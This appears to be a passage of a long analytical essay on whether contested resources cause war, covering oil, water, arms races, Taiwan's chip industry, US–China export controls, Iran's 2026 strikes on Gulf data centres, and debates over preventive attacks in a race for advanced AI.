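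It is less clear whether oil attracts attacks. In the working paper, large producers were attacked somewhat less often than other states, and only very small countries with a lot of oil per person were attacked more. *The Hard Power of Natural Resources* (2018), a later article by the same researchers, studies pairs of states from 1946 to 2001. According to the summary *Oil Wealth Raises The Risk Of Interstate Military Disputes*, the article finds that countries with large reserves are attacked more often, and again finds no effect for output per person. Both results could be right, because reserves differ from current output, but neither is strong evidence on its own.

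The studies also disagree about which side starts conflicts. Caselli and colleagues found that, among neighbours, the oil-rich country is less likely to be classified as the attacker, especially if its oil is near the border. Indra de Soysa, Erik Gartzke and Tove Grete Lie (2011) had found that oil-rich countries were more likely to start conflicts with oil-poor ones. Caselli and colleagues say the difference may arise because they studied only neighbours and used more statistical controls. The classifications are also open to question, because coders have to judge which side wanted to change the existing situation, and a state that expects to be attacked may strike first.

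### How oil can cause disputes but few conquests

These studies can all be right about disputes even if Meierding is right that states almost never start a major war to seize oil. One reason is that the dispute data include very small incidents. In 1998, for example, the Philippines arrested 20 Chinese fishermen near the Spratly Islands, and the confrontation ended with warning shots at a fishing boat. Nobody died, but the episode counts as a militarized dispute, as does the 1995 war between Ecuador and Peru. Patrol boats and survey ships are common around offshore fields, so there are many chances for such incidents.

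Caselli and colleagues exclude threats and shows of force from their main results, but most of the remaining cases are far below war. Only about one in fourteen cases of force in their data reached the level of war. Oil near a border could therefore add dozens of clashes without adding a war, and those clashes need not be attempts to take the oil.

For wars alone, the yearly risk was 0.4% for an average pair of countries and 2.6% when only one country had oil and it lay right at the border. That is a big increase, but it rests on roughly 95 of almost 24,000 observations. The Iran–Iraq War alone touched nine calendar years, so a few long wars can have a large effect on the estimate. The data also do not show what either side wanted. The results were weaker and less consistent when the outcome was a change of border, which would be closer to conquest.

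When an exporter spends its oil money on arms and then attacks another state, the statistics will link oil to the dispute even if the victim has no oil. Oil gave Libya under Muammar Gaddafi the means to fight repeatedly in Chad, which did not export oil at the time.

Foreign powers can also add to the number of disputes while making conquest less likely. In 1987 and 1988 the American navy escorted Kuwaiti tankers through the Persian Gulf and clashed with Iran several times, though neither country was trying to capture an oilfield. But the expectation that outsiders will protect a small oil exporter probably deters some of its neighbours from invading, and it may have deterred an invasion of Kuwait in 1961.

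### Water

Aaron Wolf started from a list of 412 international crises between 1918 and 1994 and found no wars over water and seven skirmishes, in three of which nobody fired a shot. The list covers crises of every kind, so he did not pick his cases for their connection to water. However, it leaves out disputes too small to count as crises.

In *International Waters* (2003), Wolf, Yoffe and Giordano later collected 1,831 events from 1948 to 1999 between states that shared rivers. About two-thirds were cooperative, such as treaties and joint projects. Only 37 involved violence, and 30 of those were between Israel and a neighbour. This is strong evidence that states usually manage to share rivers. However, the totals do not show how much was at stake, because a treaty and a shooting each count as one event.

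*Shared Rivers and Interstate Conflict* (Toset, Gleditsch and Hegre, 2000) found that between 1880 and 1992, two neighbouring states were more likely to have a militarized dispute if they shared a river. This effect was much smaller than the effect of being neighbours. Rivers may also lead to disputes for reasons other than water, because they often form borders and can change course.

The Pacific Institute's chronology lists about 420 violent events involving water in 2024, up from 235 in 2022. These include fights between farmers in the same country and attacks on pipes and pumping stations in the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. Better reporting may also explain part of the increase. The events closest to a water war between states have been small. In April 2021, a quarrel at a water intake on the disputed border between Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan led to fighting that killed more than 50 people.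 In 2025, India suspended its treaty with Pakistan on the Indus rivers after gunmen killed tourists in Kashmir, but the fighting that followed was about that attack.

### Arms races

Michael Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, studied 99 serious disputes involving major powers between 1816 and 1965. He found that disputes between states in an arms race nearly always ended in war, while other disputes hardly ever did. Paul Diehl (1983) repeated the test and found a much smaller difference.

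| Study | Wars among disputes with an arms race | Wars among other disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |

The two studies counted disputes differently. Wallace treated each pair of opponents as a separate case, so the two world wars gave him many cases of an arms race followed by war. Diehl merged the pairs that belonged to the same dispute. He also counted an arms race only if both states had raised military spending by at least 8% a year for three years. On Wallace's index, a very fast build-up by one side could make up for a slow one by the other.

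Diehl was right to merge the pairs, because Germany's quarrels with France and Russia in 1914 were not independent of each other. But this left him with only 12 disputes that followed an arms race, three of which led to war. With one fewer war, the rate would have been 17% instead of 25%, close to the 14% for other disputes. His study therefore shows that Wallace's result was much too strong, but it can't rule out a moderate effect.

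In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Susan Sample used a longer list of disputes between major powers, from 1816 to 1993, and found that arms races did make escalation more likely, even with Diehl's stricter measure. Diehl had counted several disputes as cases in which an arms race did not lead to war, but the same states went to war with each other within five years. In Sample's later work, the relationship largely disappears after 1945, perhaps because nuclear weapons made the major powers more careful.

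An arms race may also be a symptom of the quarrel that leads to war. Governments buy weapons when they expect to fight, so arms races and wars would occur together even if the weapons had no effect of their own. All three studies also leave out arms races that never led to a dispute, so the rates in the table do not give the chance that a new arms race will end in war. For example, if 10 of 40 arms races led to a serious dispute and 5 of those disputes led to war, half of the disputes would have ended in war, but only one in eight of the arms races.

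### Contests nobody has counted

Nobody seems to have compiled a dataset of contests between states over technologies that includes the ones that ended peacefully. Fuhrmann and Kreps's data on nuclear programmes come closest, but they cover a single technology. The Issue Correlates of War project takes the right approach by listing claims to territory, sea areas and rivers whether or not anyone threatened force, but it has no such list for technologies. There is little evidence even on minerals other than oil. Colgan found no sign that they have the same effect as oil, but his data included only seven country-years in which a revolutionary government had large mineral revenues.

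Without such a list, people tend to argue from famous wars. Suppose states had contested 200 technologies since 1850 and four of the contests had led to war. Someone who looked only at the wars would find four striking examples and might conclude that such contests are very dangerous, although 98% of them ended without war. To find out whether the technologies caused the four wars, one would also need to know how often similar states fought over other things. If that rate was also 2%, the technologies probably made no difference.

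Disputes that ended peacefully are hard to collect. Few people remember the convention that ended the dispute over Marconi's radio stations, and many rivalries over patents or export licences never reach a foreign ministry. A list drawn from diplomatic histories would miss many of these disputes and make contests over technology look more violent than they are.

Counting only wars can also hide coercion. Japan opened its ports in 1854 because it feared Perry's steamships, but a dataset that recorded only whether a war followed would put this in the same category as the radio convention. To tell them apart, it would also need to record whether a state gave way under threat.

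## Chip factories in Taiwan and data centres in the Gulf

Advanced AI runs on thousands of specialised chips at a time in large data centres. Most of these chips come from Taiwan, which governs itself but which China claims as its territory, so people often predict that a war over Taiwan would be a war over chips. Data centres have already come under attack. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

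### Why the most advanced chips come from Taiwan

Most companies that design advanced chips, such as Nvidia, pay a contract manufacturer, known as a foundry, to make them. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which Morris Chang founded in 1987 with support from the Taiwanese government.

TSMC is a good example of Ding and Dafoe's cumulative logic. A factory for the most advanced chips costs around $20 billion, and engineers learn to reduce defects as they make huge numbers of chips. The foundry with the most customers therefore improves fastest and can best afford the next factory. Haver Analytics adds that Taiwan specialised early and that customers trust its manufacturers to protect their designs.

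TSMC's market share depends on how the market is defined. It had a record 72.5% of contract manufacturers' revenue in the second quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9% and China's largest foundry, SMIC, third with 5.4%, according to UDN's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準*. In *Foundry 2.0*, Zeng (2026) expects TSMC to have only 44% in 2026 of a wider market that includes companies making their own chips. The most relevant figure for AI is TSMC's share of the most advanced chips, which is over 90% according to DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026).

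TSMC has some competition. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung released chips of the 2-nanometre generation in early 2026, before TSMC's first was due. (A smaller number means more tightly packed transistors.) But releasing a first product does not show that either company can match TSMC's output.

TSMC is also building factories abroad. According to a CNBC story in MEXC's *Apa arti kesepakatan AS-Taiwan bagi 'perisai silikon' pulau tersebut*, Taiwan's government requires these factories to stay at least two generations behind TSMC's best technology at home. The factory in Arizona had recently started making 4-nanometre chips and was due to make 2-nanometre chips by 2030.

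### What an invader would capture

A TSMC factory could not run for long without foreign suppliers. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on silicon. Each machine contains German mirrors and an American light source. Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals, and American companies supply most of the design software. Most of the memory in AI chips comes from South Korea.

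In 2022 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that nobody could control the company by force, because its factories depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could disable its machines remotely.

An invader would need the staff too. Wendell Huang, TSMC's finance chief, told CNBC that the company sends hundreds of engineers back and forth between its Taiwanese sites when it starts making a new generation of chips. Some of them would probably flee an invasion, and the rest would be hard to coerce.

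China would still gain something from seizing Taiwan's chip factories. The conquerors Liberman studied made good use of captured industry, and Chinese foundries could learn from TSMC's documents, spare machines and any engineers who cooperated. Taiwan's older factories, which make simpler chips, would be easier to keep running. An attacker might also be content to stop the factories, since that would hurt the United States. But seizing Taiwan's advanced chip industry and running it for profit, as Chile did with the nitrate works, looks close to hopeless.

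### Whether chips protect Taiwan

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the phrase "silicon shield" in a 2001 book, where he argued that the chip industry protects Taiwan. Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, made the same argument in 2021. The industry could protect Taiwan because China buys many Taiwanese chips and would lose them in a war, and because the United States might fight to secure its own supply.

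Sravan Kundojjala, an analyst quoted by MEXC, expects an attack on Taiwan to cause an economic depression, and he thinks the chip industry will protect Taiwan until the end of the decade. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, a tenth of its yearly output. However, much of that loss would come from sanctions and disrupted shipping, which would deter China even if Taiwan made no chips, so it is hard to say how much the chips add to deterrence.

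Others think the factories make Taiwan a more tempting target. The best evidence is a 2022 speech by Chen Wenling, the chief economist of a Chinese government think tank. She said that if the West imposed sanctions on China like those on Russia, China had to take Taiwan and seize TSMC. She also complained that TSMC was moving production to the United States. But she was an economist giving her own view, and no Chinese leader is publicly known to have made a comparable statement.

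A third view is that chips hardly enter into Beijing's reasons. The dispute began in 1949, when the losing side in China's civil war retreated to Taiwan. China shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1954 and 1958, about thirty years before TSMC existed. China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 allows force if Taiwan secedes, if major events occur that would lead to secession, or if no hope of peaceful unification remains. It does not mention industry. Even when Taiwan and the United States signed a chip deal in January 2026, China's foreign ministry objected that countries with diplomatic relations with Beijing should not sign any agreement with Taiwan.

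Official statements are weak evidence of China's motives, because a government that wanted the factories would still talk about national unity. The earlier crises are much stronger evidence, because China nearly went to war over Taiwan before the island had a chip industry worth seizing.

American intelligence agencies also treat the question mainly as one of unification. William Burns, then head of the CIA, said in 2023 that President Xi Jinping had told his armed forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027 but had not necessarily decided to do so. In March 2026 the agencies judged that China did not plan to invade in 2027 and had no fixed timetable. They expected China's decision to depend on factors such as its military readiness, Taiwan's politics and whether the United States would intervene.

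Chips could affect that last consideration a good deal. In 2023 Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, estimated that losing TSMC's production would initially cost the world economy between $600 billion and $1 trillion a year. For the United States, Taiwanese chips are a supply under threat, somewhat like Gulf oil in 1990, so they may help turn a Chinese attack on Taiwan into a war between China and the United States. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, warns that the chip industry that protects Taiwan could become a trap for the United States.

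### Moving production to the United States

The American government wants to depend less on Taiwan for chips. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in January 2026 that he aimed to bring 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. By September TSMC had committed $265 billion to American factories, according to *Taiwan's chip prowess is built on democracy and rule of law* (The Straits Times, 2026). *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (Deutscher, 2026) reports a further investment in December.

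If this succeeds, the United States will have less reason to defend Taiwan. Taiwan's government seems to understand the danger. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026) describes the government's promise to keep the best technology at home, although it would also want to do that for jobs and tax revenue. The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure* (2026) reports that Taiwan, which few countries recognise, uses its chips to win foreign support.

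The United States sent its navy to protect Taiwan in 1950 and had a defence treaty with it from 1955 to 1979, when Taiwan had almost no chip industry. American support would probably weaken if the factories moved abroad, but there is no reason to expect it to end.

### The proposal to destroy the factories

"Broken Nest", a 2021 article by Jared McKinney and Peter Harris published by the US Army War College, proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded. McKinney and Harris hoped the threat would deter China because taking Taiwan would then deprive China's own industry of chips. Robert O'Brien, a former American national security adviser, said in 2023 that the United States and its allies would never let the factories fall into Chinese hands.

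Taiwanese officials disliked the idea. Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, told legislators in 2022 that there was no need to blow anything up, because TSMC could not make advanced chips without foreign equipment. When an American congressman mentioned the proposal in 2023, Taiwan's defence minister said the armed forces would not tolerate anyone blowing up Taiwanese facilities.

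The threat also works only against an attacker that cares about the factories. Suppose control of Taiwan is worth 200 to China, and the captured factories account for 10 of that. If China has a 60% chance of winning and would lose 110 by fighting, war is worth 0.6 × 200 − 110 = 10. If Taiwan is certain to destroy the factories, war is worth 0.6 × 190 − 110 = 4, and China still attacks. Because the threat reduces the value of war by only 6, it would deter China only if China were already nearly indifferent between attacking and not attacking.

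McKinney and Harris can reply that China would also lose the chips it buys, which might matter more to it than owning the factories. But the fighting would probably stop production anyway, so a threat to destroy the factories adds little to that loss. Carrying out the threat would ruin Taiwan's economy, even if the invasion failed. A threat from the United States might also suggest that Washington cared more about the chips than about the island.

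### American export controls

In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for selling China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. The rules can cover chips made in Taiwan, because TSMC uses American technology. Nvidia designed slower chips for China, and in October 2023 the United States extended the rules to many of them. The Netherlands and Japan also restricted sales of chip-making machines in 2023, and in December 2024 the United States added advanced memory to its rules.

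The Trump administration has changed its policy on chip sales to China several times. It stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the American government received 25% of the revenue, and in January 2026 the government began to consider such sales case by case. The change did not cover Nvidia's newest chips.

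Taiwan is moving closer to the American export rules. In October 2026 its economy minister said the government would add AI servers and advanced chips to its list of controlled goods, according to Asianet Newsable's *Amid TSMC-Terafab Talks, Taiwan Said To Be Mulling Greater Curbs*. Shipping them to China without permission would become a crime, though he gave no date for the change. Nvidia's chips were still reaching Chinese buyers through alleged smuggling networks in southeast Asia.

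### Whether the controls make war more likely

This record gives the Chinese government good reason to expect future cut-offs, even in months when sales are allowed. In Copeland's theory, such expectations can lead a dependent state to attack, as they may have led Japan to do in 1941. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes an exercise in which the players representing the United States blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. The announcement reflects what the exercise's designers believed and doesn't show what China would do.

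The comparison with Japan fails on the most important point, which is whether war can secure the supply. In the earlier example of a threatened supply, a cut-off was worth −60 to the buyer and a war to capture a replacement was worth 20. If the captured factories don't work, war causes the same shortage as a cut-off, plus the losses from fighting. If those losses are 30, war is worth −90, so the buyer should prefer peace even if it is certain to be cut off.

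Export controls could still make war more likely by weakening the silicon shield. Suppose a war that stopped Taiwan's factories would deprive China of chips worth 30 units. If export controls had already taken away 20, war would deprive it of only 10 more. The effect may be smaller in practice, because China still buys many ordinary chips from Taiwan for phones, computers and machinery.

China might also want to halt the factories, rather than capture them, if it feared that the chips they supply to its rival would shift power towards that rival. The strength of this motive depends on how much military power advanced AI turns out to give.

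So far China has mostly responded by building its own chip industry. In May 2024 it set up its third fund for chip companies, worth about $47 billion. Measured by market share, progress has been slow. China's three largest foundries had a combined share of 8.5% in the second quarter of 2026, down from about 9.7% in 2022, according to UDN. But TSMC's rapid growth explains much of the decline, since SMIC's revenue rose by 20% in that quarter alone.

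The timing of China's military exercises around Taiwan also counts against the idea that chip controls drive them. The first of the recent large exercises came in August 2022, two months before the controls began, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the American House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Later exercises followed President Tsai's meeting with Pelosi's successor in 2023, and President Lai Ching-te's inauguration and National Day speech in 2024. Although exercises are not war, they suggest which events Beijing chooses to protest.

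### China's rare-earth controls

China can cut off supplies too. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets. These magnets go into electric motors, missiles and some chip-making machines.

In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. Some carmakers soon had to stop production lines. That autumn, the United States extended its own controls to companies owned by those already on its blacklist. A few days later, in October, China announced controls on five more metals and on foreign goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Trump then threatened an extra 100% tariff. On 30 October he met Xi in South Korea, and the two governments agreed to suspend their newest controls for a year, though China's licensing rules from April stayed in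 place.

This resembles the spiral in Copeland's theory, in which each side's precautions confirm the other's fears. But because each country could hurt the other immediately, both had a reason to make a deal quickly. In 1941, by contrast, Japan had nothing the United States needed nearly as badly as Japan needed oil.

The agreement did not end either country's dependence, and neither can be sure the other will keep to it, so both are looking for other suppliers. Japan did the same after China held back rare earths in 2010 during a dispute over islands. It lent money to Lynas, an Australian mining company, and bought less from China.

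### How far chips resemble oil

Chips resemble oil in that armies and whole economies depend on both, production is concentrated in a few places, and governments can withhold either to put pressure on an opponent. But the differences mostly make a war to seize chips less likely than a war to seize oil.

All four of Meierding's obstacles to profiting from captured oil would be greater for captured chip factories. The machines in a chip factory are much easier to damage than an oilfield. The occupier would have to control the skilled workers as well as the territory. Other states could stop production by refusing to send parts, without using force or a blockade. ASML is also harder to replace than any foreign oil company.

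A government can also build chip factories in its own country, whereas it cannot create an oilfield. A government that fears losing its supply of chips therefore has a peaceful alternative to conquest, although building the factories may take a decade and cost far more than buying from TSMC.

Chips are not used up as oil is, so a country cut off from new chips keeps the computing power it already has. It may still fall far behind a rival that keeps adding more. If two rivals each start with 100 units of computing power, and one is cut off while the other doubles its stock every year, then after three years the first still has 100 and the second has 800. A chip embargo is less likely than an oil embargo to cause a sudden emergency, and more likely to cause a gradual loss of relative power. Gradual changes leave more time to bargain, unless the extra computing power suddenly produces a decisive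 advantage.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) quotes AWS as reporting structural damage, lost power and water damage from firefighting. The Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

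The strikes interrupted banking, payments and delivery apps in the region, but caused no worldwide outage. AWS divides each region into at least three zones, which can take over from each other. If each of three zones has a 1% chance of failing in a given month, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together in only about 0.03% of months. But an enemy that can reach one zone can usually reach the others, so this protection works much better against accidents than against war.

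Bahrain's zones did fail together. The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network knocked out* (2026) reports that attacks disrupted services there twice in March and again in April. The April attack put the whole region offline. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports AWS's September announcement that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of its three Emirati zones. Most customers had already moved, because AWS had advised them in March to leave.

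Iran gave two reasons. In March the Fars News Agency said Iran had attacked the Bahrain site to identify its role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work, according to *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). The American military uses AWS, and news organisations reported that the military had used Anthropic's AI model Claude, which runs on AWS, to help choose targets in Iran. It is not known whether any of this work took place in the Gulf or was affected by the strikes.

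On 31 March Iran declared 18 American technology companies military targets, according to News On AIR (2026). After hitting Bahrain again, the Revolutionary Guards said they were retaliating for assassinations of Iranians (China Daily, *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain*, 2026). They also claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai, which the authorities there denied. In July they claimed to have destroyed more of Amazon's equipment in Bahrain with cruise missiles, but nobody could confirm this (Altawell, *Iran's IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, 2026).

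The data centres were targets in a war that had begun for other reasons, and Iran did not want to own them. On the same day as the April strike, the Guards also claimed attacks on airbases, steel companies and an aluminium plant, so they seem to have been targeting valuable sites with American connections in general. The damage to AI was limited because these were ordinary cloud data centres used mainly by businesses and governments.

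The United Arab Emirates has nevertheless changed its plans for one of the world's largest AI sites, a 5-gigawatt campus it was building on ten square miles in Abu Dhabi. In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening the first part of the campus, Stargate UAE, which lies near an airbase used by American troops. Four people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the project would now probably become a network of data centres across the country, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The UAE was also considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, and storing the most sensitive data inside mountains.

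The Tehran Times article *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* (2026) presents this as a defeat for a country that had tied itself to American forces. G42, the Emirati company in charge, says work is going ahead as planned, and Reuters' sources expect the first phase to continue with some added protection.

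## Preventive attack in the race for advanced AI

Analysts of the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI) worry that a state might bomb or sabotage a rival's data centres because it fears how strong AGI would make the rival. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 for a similar reason, fearing an Iraqi nuclear bomb. Iran's drones hit Amazon's data centres, but in a war that had begun for other reasons.

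### The four premises

The argument that a race to AGI could cause war depends on four claims:

- AGI would give the first state to build it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all rivals.
- A rival would see this coming while it still had time to act.
- An attack would stop the leader's programme or delay it by a useful amount.
- The attacker could bear the consequences.

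If all four are true, the rival faces the sudden and lasting loss of power that makes preventive war attractive. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual case for racing leads to the same conclusion. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than AGI, would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. If both assumptions hold, the United States has reason to start a superintelligence project and China has equal reason to stop it.

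Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how such an advantage might arise. AI systems could help design better AI systems, which would speed up further research, so a small lead might quickly become enormous. Some writers think the winner could then find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The rival would lose its secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

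Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, doubts that building AGI would automatically make a state more powerful. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, he argues that a state would still have to apply AGI to particular tasks, and do so more cheaply than by other methods. AGI could also weaken the state that built it, if the state lost control of the system or if AGI upset the country's politics.

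American politicians talk about AI as a race. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and in September 2026 President Trump said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" His remark could be about markets and prestige, and does not necessarily mean that he expects the winner to be able to dominate the loser. According to CNAS, AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government, but China's AI community considers it less important than Silicon Valley does.

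*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, predicts that China will follow American progress closely, because American projects probably cannot keep Chinese spies out. It also says that more of the influential people in China seem to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If these doubters are wrong, China could have good information about an American project and still not see the danger in time.

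A war over AGI could start even if AGI would not bring a decisive advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by two of Rendall's co-authors, says that states have an incentive to fight if they believe it would.

If each of the four claims had an even chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all four are true would be about 6%. However, they are probably not independent, because stronger evidence that AGI would be decisive makes rivals more likely both to notice that evidence and to accept great risks to prevent AGI.

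### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, proposed using the threat of attack to keep the peace. They called the idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might first spy on it, then secretly spoil the training of its AI models, then attack power supplies or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. In theory, no state would try, because each would know that its rivals would stop it.

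Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers are already roughly in this position. They want governments to make it more stable, for example by agreeing on the steps of escalation and building data centres far from cities. They prefer MAIM to three other strategies: lifting all restraints on AI, hoping that every country will stop voluntarily at some danger point, and seeking a monopoly through a single government-led project.

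Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) should work best if rivals can see what each state is building, as in Debs and Monteiro's model. But AI seems closer to their dangerous case, in which rivals can only suspect what a state is building. A satellite can photograph a data centre but not the AI system that engineers are training inside it.

There is also no obvious moment to attack an AI project. Israel could bomb the Iraqi reactor before Iraq loaded the fuel, but AI models improve every few months, and a rival may not be able to tell an ordinary new model from a bid for dominance. A state could therefore cross its rival's limit without meaning to, or the rival could attack a project that posed no danger.

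Sabotage might also not work well enough to deter anyone. Rendall and colleagues cite writers who disagree about whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's programme. If an attack would delay the leader by only a few months, the leader may decide to carry on and improve its security.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an article in a RAND newsletter, calls MAIM compelling but objects to relying on threats of attack to keep AI under control. It proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

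Protecting data centres from attack would weaken Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), because the threat of sabotage works only while they are vulnerable. A state that puts its data centres inside a mountain has less reason to fear a preventive attack, but its rivals lose their means of stopping a bid for dominance. Moving the data centres takes years, and a rival may decide to strike before the work is finished. American and Israeli officials similarly reportedly saw Iran's tunnelling as one reason to consider a third round of strikes.

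### Stokes's proposal to study an attack on China

In August 2026 Stokes recommended that the United States run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He divides the race into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to build it, only one has it, and both have it. He warns that the phases may be hard to distinguish if nobody can tell when AGI has arrived.

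TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes the options Stokes discusses. One is to sabotage the systems of the leader in the AI race through physical infiltration or cyberattack, which he thinks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He calls missile and bomb attacks the most dangerous option, but wrote that in some circumstances the government should consider them even before China had AGI. Officials would have to decide which sites to hit and weigh the risk of a general war.

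TechRadar's headline makes the proposal sound more like a call for war than it was. Stokes assumes AGI's arrival only for the sake of the analysis, although TechRadar says the report suggests that AGI is inevitable. His other recommendations include opening diplomatic channels with China and preparing to steal or copy AGI technology if China gets it first. If theft worked, it would be much safer than bombing, and no country could expect to keep a monopoly for long.

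*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in China's state-run Global Times, called the proposal a fantasy of force and warned that it could become official policy because CNAS has close ties to the US government. An editorial is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders expect. But American discussion of a preventive strike gives them a reason to hide or harden their data centres, which could make American officials more suspicious.

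The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, records no incident connected with the proposal.

### RAND's estimate of the risk

The most detailed study of the question comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out a framework of variables that affect the risk of preventive war. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of the founders of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the four main ones from the later version of the study:

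- the size, speed and other features of the expected shift in power
- how well the different ways of preventing it would work
- what they would cost
- how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems, including a conflict in which the rival makes excessive demands once it is stronger

The four premises omit the last variable, which matters a good deal. The United States did not seriously consider attacking Britain or France when they were building nuclear weapons, because it did not expect to fight them.

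The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines three scenarios for preventive military action and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. According to the passages Clark quotes, the risk is highest if leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting benefit from being first. If AI instead spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that has fallen behind can still hope to catch up.

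A state with a monopoly on AGI is more likely to attack than a state trying to prevent a rival's monopoly, even though being dominated by a rival is worse than having an equal. The other variables can outweigh this difference in stakes. A state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act before anyone has built AGI, when it can't be sure that AGI is possible, that it will be decisive or that the rival is close. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, and it may also have better cyberweapons and better defences against retaliation.

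Suppose a state that is behind would lose 100 if its rival gained a decisive advantage, and sees a 30% chance of this. An attack has a 40% chance of preventing it, so attacking would reduce the state's expected loss by 0.3 × 0.4 × 100 = 12. If the attack itself would bring losses of 30, the state should not attack. Now suppose the holder of a monopoly would lose only 60 if its rival caught up, but sees an 80% chance of this. Its better weapons give an attack a 70% chance of working and reduce the losses from attacking to 20. The attack would then reduce its expected loss by 0.8 × 0.7 × 60 = 33.6, which is more than the 20 it would lose by attacking.

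This calculation leaves out nuclear war. If an attack also carries a 5% chance of a nuclear war that would cost either state 1,000, the expected cost of attacking rises by 50, to 80 for the state that is behind and 70 for the monopoly holder, so neither should attack. With these numbers, both of RAND's findings hold.

A state with a monopoly on AGI has a reason to attack only if it expects to lose its lead. If AGI speeds up further research so much that the leader keeps pulling ahead, the leader can wait. The danger of a preventive attack is greatest if AGI gives its owner a large advantage that a rival could match within a year or two.

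The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve it. It had few bombs, did not know where the Soviet nuclear sites were and expected the monopoly to last longer. A state with AGI might have better intelligence and weapons, so this case is only modest evidence that such a state would not attack either.

### Whether AGI could overcome nuclear deterrence

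James Fearon, who developed the bargaining model of war, argues that AGI would not give anyone a decisive advantage over a major nuclear power. His paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

To disarm a nuclear rival, a state would have to destroy almost all of its weapons at once or shoot down almost all of those it launched. It could not test such a plan in realistic conditions. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon concludes that even a state with a huge economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear peer. He is more worried that AGI would help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass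 destruction.

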